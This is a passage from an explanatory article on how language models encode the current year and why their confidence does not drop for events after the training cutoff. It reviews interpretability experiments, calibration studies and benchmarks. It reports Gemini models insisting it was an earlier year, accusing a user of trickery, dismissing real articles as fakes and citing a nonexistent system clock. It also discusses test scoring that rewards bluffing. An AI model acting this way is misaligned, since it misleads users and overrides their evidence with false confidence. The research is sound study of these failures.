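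All 13 were base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further to act as assistants. The associative year was off from the stated cutoff by an average of 0.85 years, or about 10 months, compared with 2.71 years for the previous section's perplexity method on the same models. Adding a month to the phrase ("In 2023 May there") reduced the average error to nine months. More than half of that came from one model, OLMo2-7B, whose verbs didn't switch until January 2029. Without it, the average is under five months.

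However, the 13 models amount to fewer than 13 independent tests because many have the same or similar cutoffs. Five have cutoffs in September 2020, five in December 2023, and three in the first half of 2023. The method has therefore been right about roughly two periods. Its errors were mostly in one direction, with eight models switching too early and only one too late, as one would expect if the training data covers the last months before a cutoff thinly.

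The result does not depend on the exact phrase. A similar switch appeared with six other openings, including "In the magic show in 2020, there magically". The researchers also put the verb before the year and compared whole sentences, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2020" and "The mood is celebratory in 2020". The probability of both kinds of sentence rose as the year approached the cutoff, then dropped sharply.

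Counting verbs in the training text produces much the same year. The training text of the OLMo2 models is public and came in two stages, a large general collection followed by a smaller, more carefully chosen one. The researchers counted how often each verb followed "In [year] there" in a sample of each stage and applied the same rule to the counts, which gave 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. The smaller OLMo2 model's associative year moved from 2021 after the first stage to 2023 after the second, and the larger model's moved from 2022 to 2024. The associative year therefore seems to reflect how people wrote about each year in the training text, and a model could have one without representing anything like "today".

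### The year the model gives when asked

A model's declarative current year is the year it gives when a prompt asks what year it is. This is different from its self-reported cutoff. The researchers used ten prompts, took the model's most probable answer to each, and averaged the years. Assistants got instructions like "As of today, what is the year?" Base models continue text and don't reliably follow instructions, so they got sentence openings such as "Today, the year is".

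The base models did not consistently give the same year. At the end of pretraining, OLMo2-1B's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the prompts, and the model assigned its answer a probability of about 6%. Developers then trained it on example requests and good responses, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. After that, it answered 2023 to every prompt, with an average probability of 60%. OLMo2-7B also settled on 2023.

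The answer 2023 can't be right, because the training data ran to December 2023 and nobody could have used the finished model that year. The paper scores the answer by whether it matches the training cutoff, which it does. A model reasoning well about its own situation would put most of its probability on later years, because people always use a model some time after its training data ends.

To find out why the model answered 2023, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning of OLMo2-1B with altered examples. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, about a quarter of the data, the model still consistently gave one year, but the year was 2021 and the probability fell to 19%. When they shifted every year in the examples by a constant, the answer shifted too, and a model fine-tuned on dates moved 200 years forward gave the current year as 2223. Fine-tuning thus trains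 the model to give a single year, and the dates in the examples largely determine which year it gives.

### Moving one year and not the other

If both measures drew on a single internal date, changing one would change the other. The researchers tried several ways of moving OLMo2-1B to a new year. One was a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, reading "The current year is" followed by the target. Another was the fine-tuning on shifted dates. They also edited the weights directly, with one edit aimed at the declared year and another at the link between years and verb tenses. For two of the eight targets that they tried with every method, the results were:

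| Method | Target 1988: declarative | Target 1988: associative | Target 2041: declarative | Target 2041: associative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, after fine-tuning with such prompts | 1988 | 2022 | 2041 | 2024 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted dates | 1988 | 2020 | 2041 | 2040 |
| Weight edit aimed at the declared year | 1988 | 2023 | 2041 | 2020 |
| Weight edit aimed at verb tense | 2023 | 1988 | 2023 | 2041 |

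The researchers tested the system prompt most thoroughly, using every year from 1900 to 2250 as a target. After fine-tuning that included such a prompt, the declarative year matched the target in 94.6% of the 351 cases, and the associative year matched in 1.7% (six cases). The associative year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so those six targets were already close to it.

The paper reports that fine-tuning on shifted dates also failed, because the associative year matched only one of eight targets exactly. Exact matching makes the result look worse than it was. The associative year reached 2040 for a target of 2041 and 2050 for a target of 2058, so the method can move it forward by a few decades. The method could not move the year back, however, and the associative year was 2020 for all four targets before 2023.

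The 94.6% and 1.7% figures also come from one small model. Among the other models given system prompts, the largest Qwen3.5 tested, with 27 billion weights, matched every target when asked for the year and 53.3% of targets in its verbs. Qwen3.5-9B matched every target when asked and about 1% in its verbs. Gemma3-4B reversed the usual order, with 23% for the declared year and 40% for the verbs. There was no steady trend with model size. No model's declared year consistently agreed with the year implied by its verbs, and no model's verbs followed the prompt reliably.

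### Swapping activations between prompts

A linear probe could easily learn to tell the activations for "In 1960, there" from those for "In 2040, there", since the prompts themselves differ, but this would not show that the model uses the difference to choose a verb. To test this, the researchers used a method called an interchange intervention, in which they changed the activations and observed the effect on the output.

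It takes two runs of the model. In the first, on a source prompt such as "In 2040, there", the researchers record the residual stream at one layer, at the last token of the year. In the second, on a base prompt such as "In 1960, there", they stop at the same place and replace part of the vector with its counterpart from the first run. Replacing the whole vector would carry over everything the model has computed about 2040 at that point. They therefore replace only the part that lies along a single direction $u$, a vector of length one:

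$$h'=h_{\text{base}}+\bigl(u\cdot h_{\text{source}}-u\cdot h_{\text{base}}\bigr)\,u.$$

Suppose the value along $u$ is −3 for 1960 and 2 for 2040. The swap then adds $5u$ to the vector for 1960 and leaves the other directions unchanged. If the model now continues with "will", changing that one value was enough to change the tense.

To find the direction $u$, the team used distributed alignment search, which adjusts $u$ until swaps produce the source prompt's tense as often as possible. They trained it on 20,480 pairs of prompts with years from 1000 to 4000, and tested it on 1,024 pairs made from other prompts. They repeated the search for every layer of OLMo2-7B and every token of the prompt. At the last token of the year, they found directions in layers 4 through 22 that controlled the tense.

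In 14% of the test pairs, both years called for the same tense, so a swap that does nothing should score 14%. A randomly chosen direction also scored 14%. The team then ran the search on a copy of the model with random weights and it scored zero, so the search cannot create the effect in a network that has learned nothing.

A successful swap is stronger evidence than an accurate probe because it shows that changing the activation changes the output. But the search selects $u$ for its effect, so it might have found a way to change the tense that the model does not ordinarily use. A cruder experiment makes this less likely. The researchers zeroed the output of attention or feed-forward steps, five layers at a time. The tense changed most when they did this in early layers at the position of the year and in late layers at the end of the prompt. This is consistent with the model first working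 out what kind of year it has been given, then passing the result to the position where it picks the verb.

Similar zeroing revealed no such path for the declarative year. The places that mattered varied with the wording of the question. The first token of the prompt was often the most influential, even when it had nothing to do with time.

### Why this is not yet a signal of missing knowledge

The tense direction tracks the year written in the prompt, whereas a cutoff detector needs a value inside the model that changes where its training text ends. In the early layers, the direction may not even be specific to years. When the researchers took the source value from a sum such as "4 - 3 + 1741 is", swaps succeeded more than 90% of the time at several layers up to the eighth. The success rate fell to 35% by layer 22, so the value becomes more specific to dates in later layers.

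Most questions about the news do not name a year, and without one the effect disappears. The team wrote 29 openings that name an event from 2010 to 2028, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". A model that recalled when those Games were due, and compared that date with the year it took to be the present, should have switched to the future tense. Neither OLMo2 model did, before or after fine-tuning, and both used mostly the past tense even for events years beyond the cutoff. This may be partly because writers usually narrate events in the past tense. Whatever the reason, the tense did not indicate that the model could not know about the event.

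Identifying the model's associative year would not show which facts it knows either, because the tense direction bears only on whether a year has passed. A model whose associative year is 2023 treats October 2022 as past, yet it may know nothing about a village election held that month. The same model may correctly name the host city of the 2028 Olympics, even though it treats 2028 as future.

A model can also present facts as current that date from well before its associative year. The Stanford team asked the OLMo2 models about 18 recurring titles and events, such as the latest Nobel laureates and the host of the latest World Cup. The base models gave the answer that was current at the cutoff only 4% of the time and a real but older answer 81% of the time, although the verbs they used implied that the present was 2023 or 2024. The fine-tuned versions declined to answer 54% of the questions,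 but gave more recent facts when they did answer.

In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) had found the same lag on a much larger scale. They built about 20,000 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023, and compared a model's answers with the correct ones for each year. Llama 2 had a stated cutoff of September 2022, but its answers fit 2019 best.

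Part of the lag came from the model giving older answers when it had also learned newer ones. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 2022 answers to questions it already had some chance of getting right, with no date in the prompt. Its score against the 2022 answers to other questions rose by up to 62%. Those questions came from different Wikipedia pages, so the model must have learned many of the answers before fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned it toward 2010 instead, its score for that year rose to as much as 2.8 times the original.

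Similarity ratings give another estimate of the year a model treats as the present, but the method is too rough to locate a training cutoff. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate how similar two years are, for every pair from 1525 to 2524. People tend to distinguish nearby things more finely than distant ones, so the researchers took the stretch where neighboring years were rated least similar as the model's reference point. Only five models had a fairly clear one. It was 2024 for GPT-4o and 2020 for the largest Qwen2.5, but 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B, whose stated cutoff is December 2023. The researchers warn that other properties of the numbers affect these estimates, and they used 2025 for every model in the rest of their analysis.

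### Models that dispute the date

On 17 November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and could not get it to accept that it was 2025. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that Karpathy showed the model news articles, images and search results. Its replies said he was trying to trick it, called the evidence AI-generated, and pointed out supposed "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model accepted the date and apologized.

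Gemini 2.5 had made the same mistake that spring. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum, a user told the model that the date was 3 April 2025. The model's written reasoning listed possible explanations and marked a typing error as the most likely. Its reply gave the date as 3 April 2024, "according to my internal system clock", though it had no such clock, and suggested that the user's computer might be set wrong. The model presumably took the day and month from the user's message and changed only the year.

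According to a post quoted in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Willison asked Google's image model Nano Banana for key events of December 2024. The response described that date as in the future, although the model's stated cutoff was June 2025.

Search results do not always correct a model's assumption about the year. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a user's account of Gemini 3 Pro, describes the model's reasoning on ordinary questions about the news in February 2026. When asked who leads the Department of War, the model found real articles but wrote in its reasoning that their 2026 dates "scream" alternate reality or satire. On another question, the prompt gave the current date, and the model's reasoning treated this as further evidence of a test. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable despite these doubts. For example, it named Pete Hegseth as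 the department's head.

These anecdotes all concern Google's models, so they don't show whether other developers' models have the same problem. They also don't show how often it happens, because people post the strange conversations and not the ordinary ones.

### From a wrong year to a denied event

A wrong sense of the present may lead models to deny events. No experiment described here tests this inference, but there is a plausible mechanism. An event's absence from the training data is evidence only that it didn't happen before the cutoff. But if a model takes the present to be the end of its training text, there is no later time in which the event could have happened, so its absence seems to rule it out. On this account, the model reasons soundly from a false premise. It would have to treat a report dated 2026 as a forecast, a mistake or a hoax, which are the explanations the Gemini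 models wrote.

A model's written reasoning doesn't prove what caused its answer, though, and a wrong year can't be the whole explanation. Perplexity denied Maduro's capture just as flatly, even though it took the date to be late 2025, only days or weeks too early.

It is also unclear which of the two years would affect how often a model denies real events. A system prompt can correct the declarative year and leave the associative one unchanged, and the Stanford team measured only the effect on verbs. Someone could test this by using the weight edits to move a model's associative year by several years, leaving its declarative year alone, and counting how often it denies real events before and after the edit.

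## Why confidence does not fall when knowledge runs out

Even a model that has the right date must still lower its confidence about things it could not have read, and some models barely do. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports how a small model did on 784 questions, most of them about events after its cutoff:

| Questions | Number | Right | Wrong | Declined | Typical probability per token |
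|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts, pre-cutoff | 143 | 62% | 38% | 0% | 0.89 |
| Obscure facts, pre-cutoff | 153 | 33% | 67% | 0% | 0.86 |
| Post-cutoff | 488 | 19% | 50% | 30% | 0.87 |

The last column converts the paper's average log-probabilities into ordinary probabilities. Accuracy was more than two thirds lower on post-cutoff events than on well-known facts, while the probability the model gave its own words hardly changed. The average includes refusals, which the paper describes as fluent and high in confidence, so the figure for the actual answers was probably a little lower. The refusals also suggest that the model had some ability to tell the difference, since it declined 147 post-cutoff questions and none of the 296 others.

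Some models are underconfident instead. On the financial facts in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, GPT-5 answered 76% correctly but reported knowing only 38%, and GPT-4o answered 50% correctly but reported knowing 20%. Some of the correct answers were presumably guesses, so the gap between actual and reported knowledge would be smaller than these figures. Llama 3.3 70B was overconfident. Its accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it kept reporting knowledge until the first quarter of 2023.

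Researchers have proposed several reasons why a model can stay confident when it lacks the knowledge to answer a question. Most of their evidence comes from general factual questions, and only some from questions about events after the training cutoff.

### No record of what is missing

A model's probabilities for the next token always add up to one, and it has no separate output for a missing fact. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that models are "always supposed to give a guess for the next word". After "The winner of the 2027 final was", the most likely continuation is a name, because sentences like that nearly always continue with one. The model can't learn from its training text which names it lacks, because nobody writing in 2025 could list the results of 2027.

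This doesn't mean that pretraining makes models overconfident across the board. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why base models tend to be calibrated. Pretraining minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\bigl[-\log \hat p(x)\bigr],$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the training text and $\hat p$ is the model's own. Suppose that the model gave too much probability to the statements it rates as likely. Scaling those probabilities down would reduce the loss, so training should already have done it.

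But the average in this formula covers only text from before the cutoff. If a model is overconfident about the following year, pretraining does not correct it, because no text from that year contributes to the loss. Kalai and colleagues list mismatches between training and use as a cause of error, but their example is a trick question about a pound of feathers and a pound of lead, not a question about events after the cutoff.

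A calibrated model will still make errors. Kalai and colleagues consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of how often the model will encounter one that wasn't in the text. They prove that a calibrated base model's error rate should be at least about that high. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result of an election held after the training cutoff doesn't appear in the training text at all.

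*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, by Google researchers Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), described overconfidence about years after the training data as "poor temporal calibration". In its example, a model asked about Alaska twenty years from now should be confident about the capital, which will probably be the same, but unsure about the governor, who is nearly impossible to predict.

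To test this, they wrote 86 statements with a blank to fill in, about things that change often, rarely or never, and moved the year forward. The Space Needle will be in the same city next year, for example, but the NBA All-Star Game probably won't. Every answer was either a country or one of the 200 largest US cities, so the researchers could measure how widely a model spread its probability over the options. They used entropy,

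$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,$$

which is zero if the model puts everything on one city and 5.3 if it gives all 200 the same probability.

Dhingra and colleagues started from T5, a Google model whose training text dates from no later than April 2019. After some training on the question format, the model had low entropy, meaning high confidence, for every year and every kind of statement. It scored only 15.3 out of 100 on a separate set of facts from 2019 and 2020, and the researchers concluded that it "remains confidently incorrect".

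"Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases" trained T5 further on a million news articles from each year between 2010 and 2018. The models became less certain as the year they were asked about moved later, and they were most uncertain about things that change often. This happened even when the articles weren't labeled with their year, although the label helped. Training on text prediction can therefore produce confidence that falls for later years, because text from many years contains evidence of how often things change. None of the models could predict the facts that did change after training.

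This is direct evidence about years after the training data, but it is old and limited. The main models had fewer than a billion weights, and the researchers warn that the 86 statements are likely to be a biased sample because they chose them themselves.

### Grading that rewards a guess

Developers train a base model further to make it an assistant, then judge it largely by its scores on standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this teaches models to bluff, as exams do with students. If a model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero.

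Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower under its rubric than an answer containing invented facts.

A penalty for wrong answers would change the incentive. Suppose that a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a confidence threshold stated in the instructions. Answering is then better than abstaining if

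$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0.$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t)>(1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p>t$. The model should answer only if its chance of being right is above the threshold. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

The model in the earlier example answers 100 post-cutoff questions and gets 15 right. Under ordinary grading it scores 15, and a model that abstains on all of them scores zero. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the first model would score 15 − 85 = −70. With a penalty of 9 points, it would score −750.

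The argument explains why a model answers, but not why it sounds sure. Under ordinary grading, "probably Smith, but I have little to go on" earns the same point as "Smith", so overconfidence doesn't affect the score. The penalty for wrong answers also works only if the model can tell how likely it is to be right. A model that puts its chances at 80% when they are really 15% would clear a 75% confidence threshold, answer, and lose 240 points on the 100 questions. Better grading would give the model a reason to act on a sign that it lacks knowledge, but only if it has such a sign.

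Telling a model not to guess doesn't always stop it from guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each reply looked certain by itself, but the differences between them showed that the model was guessing.

Kalai and colleagues support their argument with a proof and the survey of tests, neither of which is specific to events after the cutoff. If tests like these were all that shaped a model, it would guess on questions about those events too. But several models decline nearly all such questions, so their developers must also have rewarded abstention in some way. Google's Gemma 2 developers wrote that they included training data that encourages refusals.

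### What post-training does to calibration

Training after pretraining is called post-training. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

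Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tried to separate the effect of the training from that of the chat format. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and took the probability that each model gave to each of the four options as its confidence. They tested each model's base version, then the post-trained version with and without its chat template. The expected calibration errors were:

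| Model | Base | Post-trained, no chat template | Post-trained, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Most of the increase in calibration error came from the training, and a smaller part came from the chat format. Accuracy rose at both steps for all six models. Higher accuracy alone would have lowered an overconfident model's calibration error, so the increase must come from a change in confidence.

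The researchers then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed each model a question with one of the four options as the answer, placed either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier reply, and asked how likely it was to be correct. The models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own, by an average of 18 percentage points when they stated a percentage and 27 when they chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high". The difference varied a lot between models, and was only 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B's stated percentages.

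The researchers supplied all four options in turn, so the models had not come up with these answers themselves. The effect comes from the answer's position in the conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not test questions about events after the training cutoff, but if the effect also holds for such questions, asking a model "Are you sure?" after it has named a winner would produce a confidence estimate that is too high. Moving the answer into the user's message might give a better estimate, as it did on MMLU.

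Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, studied reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. The reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other, so training tries to maximize

$$J=\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}^{+}}\pi(y\mid x),$$

the total probability that the model $\pi$ gives to the set of correct responses $\mathcal{Y}^{+}$ to question $x$. Suppose that a model answers correctly in 70% of its attempts. Training pushes this toward 100%, and gives no credit for keeping some probability on alternatives when the model has reason for doubt.

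Any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward, so Ma and colleagues' stronger claim, that the best solution always puts all the probability on a single response, isn't quite right. But if a problem has only one correct answer, all the correct responses end with it, so repeated answers still agree 100% of the time. The model's probabilities change gradually as the question changes, so they can stay close to 1 on an unfamiliar question that resembles the training problems, even if the answer is wrong.

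In their experiment, this kind of training raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on competition mathematics from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Calibration error, computed using only the bins in which confidence exceeded accuracy, grew from 0.31 to 0.36. Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. When the researchers added a separate reward for stating confidence accurately, the model's calibration error across five mathematics tests was 0.13, compared with 0.44 before training, and its accuracy matched that of the ordinary method.

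These experiments cover mathematics and code. A question about an event after the training cutoff is even more unfamiliar to a model, because reasoning cannot supply the missing fact. Whether the same training makes models more confident about such events is an open question.

*LLMLagBench* provides some direct evidence that post-training affects how models answer questions about events after their cutoff. The Polish model built on Mistral's Small 3.2 attempted questions about 2025 that the original had mostly refused, and 81% of its replies to post-cutoff questions scored zero. The additional training had weakened the habit of abstaining without supplying the missing knowledge. Post-training can therefore make a model surer of the answers it gives, but it can also teach the model to answer fewer questions.

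### Familiar names

A model may decide whether to answer partly by whether it recognizes the name in the question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found evidence for this inside Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to approximate an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a list of thousands:

$$x\approx b+\sum_j a_j d_j.$$

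Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_j$ is a direction, and $a_j$ is the strength of that direction for this input. Most of the $a_j$ are zero. Researchers call these directions features, and many correspond to something a person can recognize.

The team collected about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked the models for facts about each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched for features that were active on only one of these groups across all four types. One feature they found responds to "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

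The researchers tested whether these features affect answers by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma 2 model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Editing the weights so that the model could no longer write to that direction greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player.

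The additions were large, about twice the length of the residual-stream vector, so they are better evidence of what the features can do than of what they ordinarily do. The results were weaker in other models, and in Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening the "known" feature did not reduce refusals.

The team found the features in the base model, which was not trained to refuse, but the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training seems to have connected refusal to a familiarity signal that the model already had. Anthropic describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a "can't answer" response is on by default and familiar names suppress it. The model did not recognize the name Michael Batkin and declined to say which sport he plays. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, it replied that he plays chess. Anthropic reports that the model can also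 make up an answer without this intervention when it recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person.

If this account is right, models should have trouble with new events in famous people's lives. Suppose someone asks a model with data up to 2025 whom a famous actor married in 2026. The familiar name would suppress the default refusal, and the model would name a plausible spouse. The same question about someone who became famous in 2026 would be safer, because the unfamiliar name would leave the refusal in place.

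The existing evidence does not test this prediction. Ferrando and colleagues tested 283 titles of songs released after August 2024, which they took as the models' cutoff. The "unknown" feature was active on 53% to 76% of the titles, depending on the model, and the "known" feature on 6% to 22%. But the titles were new to the models, while the prediction concerns new facts about names they already know. A proper test would ask about an old fact and a new event for each famous person, and about a new event for someone unknown before the cutoff. If the prediction is right, the model should decline questions about the unknown person much more often than questions about new events involving famous people.

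Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though. News questions often name well-known people, yet GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the news questions from after their last changepoints. These models must respond to something besides the name, perhaps a date in the question.

### Hard questions in general

People tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 11 language models. Questions usually differ in many ways besides difficulty, so the researchers designed a test, LifeEval, in which they could vary difficulty alone. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states the probability that this guess is within 1, 5, 10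 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability.

As the range narrowed from 20 years to one year, the task got harder and the models' average stated confidence fell from 80.5% to 34.2%. The real probability of being correct fell much more, from 92.0% to 9.6%.

Michael and colleagues measured this with the slope of overconfidence against difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as accuracy, and a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. The six ordinary chat models averaged 0.73, and Claude Haiku 3's slope was almost exactly 1. The five reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, averaged 0.17.

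The simplest explanation is statistical. If confidence follows accuracy only loosely, a large drop in accuracy will come with a smaller drop in confidence. Suppose a model has 80% confidence and 78% accuracy on questions about events before its cutoff, and its accuracy falls to 15% on questions about later events. Its confidence would fall to about 63% with the chat models' slope and about 28% with the reasoning models' slope, leaving it overconfident by 48 and 13 points respectively.

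Those figures may be too optimistic for post-cutoff questions. In LifeEval, the prompt shows how hard the question is, because a one-year range is clearly harder to hit than a 20-year range. "Who won the election?" reads the same whether the election was before or after the cutoff, but it is harder after the cutoff because the model wasn't trained on the result.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) shows that the difficulty does come from missing knowledge. It compared how well models and people predicted the outcomes of questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site. On questions from before their cutoffs, the models were told to act as if they did not know what had happened. Human predictions from each question's first two weeks had Brier scores of 0.232 on the pre-cutoff questions and 0.243 on the post-cutoff ones, so both sets were about equally hard. The models' average score worsened from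 0.11 to 0.24. The jump came at each model's cutoff, which was September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

The models' post-cutoff Brier score of 0.24 also limits how overconfident they can have been. A model that was always 90% sure and right half the time would score 0.41, and one that always answered 50% would score 0.25. The models' score was about as good as the human forecasters'. Models may express more doubt when asked for a forecast than when asked a plain factual question, although this comparison wasn't designed to test that.

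### When staying confident is reasonable

Most facts do not change in a year. The capital of France, the author of a novel and the height of a mountain will be the same after a model's cutoff, and a model that became unsure of everything would be useless. Even for facts that do change, the last known answer is often still right. If a fact has a probability $r$ of changing in any year, and that rate stays constant, the probability that it has not changed after $t$ years is

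$$P(\text{unchanged})=(1-r)^t.$$

Suppose that one in five heads of government leaves office each year. A model that learned all their names at its cutoff and repeats them will be right about 89% of the time after six months, 80% after one year and 64% after two. If it keeps stating 98% confidence, it will be overconfident by 18 points after one year and 34 points after two. For facts that change at a rate of 1% a year, 98% confidence would still be right after two years.

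The calculation needs the rate of change and the time since the cutoff. Dhingra and colleagues' news-trained models had learned something about the rate. The elapsed time depends on what year the model assumes it is, and a model that treats its cutoff as the present will set $t$ to zero and not lower its confidence. A model that isn't given the date could average over the period in which people are likely to use it. If its use is spread evenly from six months to two and a half years after the cutoff, the right confidence in the name of a head of government is about 72%.

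Persistence can justify an outdated answer to "Who is prime minister?", but not an invented answer to "Who won yesterday's match?", which has no earlier answer to reuse. It also gives little support for denying an event that the user has mentioned. Suppose a model assigns a 20% probability to a leader having resigned, and people are 50 times as likely to ask "Why did she resign?" if she has resigned than if she hasn't. After the model is asked that question, the odds that she has resigned should rise from 1:4 to 12.5:1, a probability of about 93%.

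A test that covers only facts that changed after the cutoff will make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose 80 of 100 heads of government are still in office one year after the cutoff, and a model names the old leader each time with 80% confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated across all 100 countries, but on the 20 whose leader has changed, it has 80% confidence and 0% accuracy. To distinguish overconfidence from a reasonable expectation that an old answer still holds, the test must also include facts that could have changed but did not.

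## Testing confidence with dated questions

A model that is less accurate about events after its cutoff should also be less confident about them. To check this, researchers need to measure accuracy and confidence on the same set of dated questions, covering events before and after the cutoff. They have asked models whether they know a fact, whether a news report is true, and how likely an event is when its outcome was still undecided at the end of training. Asking models whether they know a fact has given the clearest evidence so far. The other two tests reveal less about cutoffs than their headline figures suggest.

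### Asking a model whether it knows

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* tests this with FinDendro, a benchmark of 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from January 1999 to September 2026. The facts are 1,353 monthly values of series such as inflation and mortgage rates, 540 month-end share prices, and 333 monthly records of whether the Federal Reserve raised, lowered or kept its interest rate. The correct answer is the value published at the time, even if statisticians later revised it.

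Each numerical question offers four values, about one typical monthly change apart. For US inflation in June 2023, the options are 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%. In the first prompt, the model picks one of the four values. In the second, each value appears twice, once with the statement "I know this value" and once as a best guess with the statement "I do not know this value". The model picks one of these eight options, giving both an answer and whether it claims to know it. The researchers measure accuracy with the first prompt and confidence with the second.

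A model could do well by assuming that nothing changes. Picking the value closest to last month's gives the right answer for 47% of the numerical facts, so the researchers use only the other 1,007 to measure knowledge. The Fed left its rate unchanged in 78% of months. For questions about the rate, the researchers average the accuracy on rises, cuts and unchanged months, so a model that always answers "unchanged" scores one third. These controls leave 1,340 facts, on which guessing scores about 27%.

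As noted in the previous section, a test made up only of facts that changed can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Dated questions carry a smaller risk of this, because the model's confidence applies to the value for a specific month, not to whether an old value still holds.

To find where knowledge ends, the researchers take a model's accuracy for 2015 to 2020, $B$, and the score from guessing, $C$, and set a threshold halfway between them:

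$$T=C+\tfrac12(B-C).$$

If a model scored 60% in those years, its threshold would be 43.5%. Its knowledge ends in the last quarter for which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above the threshold. Its claims end in the last quarter for which it claims to know facts at more than half its 2015–2020 rate. The four largest models gave these results:

| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Stated cutoff | Later facts it claimed to know |
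|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | September 2024 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | none | 4% |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 | 22% |

The last column covers the facts that count toward knowledge and fall after the measured end of the model's knowledge. GPT-5 disclaimed knowledge of virtually all 231 of these facts, and 33% of its guesses about them were correct, a little above chance. On this test, three of the four models rarely claimed knowledge they could not have.

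### What GPT-5 disclaims

GPT-5's main error was underconfidence. Its overall figures of 76% correct and 38% claimed, given in the previous section, understate both its knowledge and its claims before the boundary because they include later facts. The 38% also covers all 2,226 facts, while the 76% covers only the 1,340. GPT-5 claimed to know 54% of the facts in its window that count toward knowledge. The published figures imply that it got about 85% of those facts right, or about 79% after correcting for lucky guesses. It was therefore underconfident by roughly 25 percentage points in the period its training data covered.

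When GPT-5 answered that it did not know a fact in this window, it still picked the right value 75% of the time. For example, it denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021, then chose the correct $55.51. The paper treats such cases as hidden knowledge. But the options are spaced a typical month's movement apart, so a model could pick the right one by remembering only that Intel traded in the mid-fifties, and its answer that it did not know the price would still be accurate.

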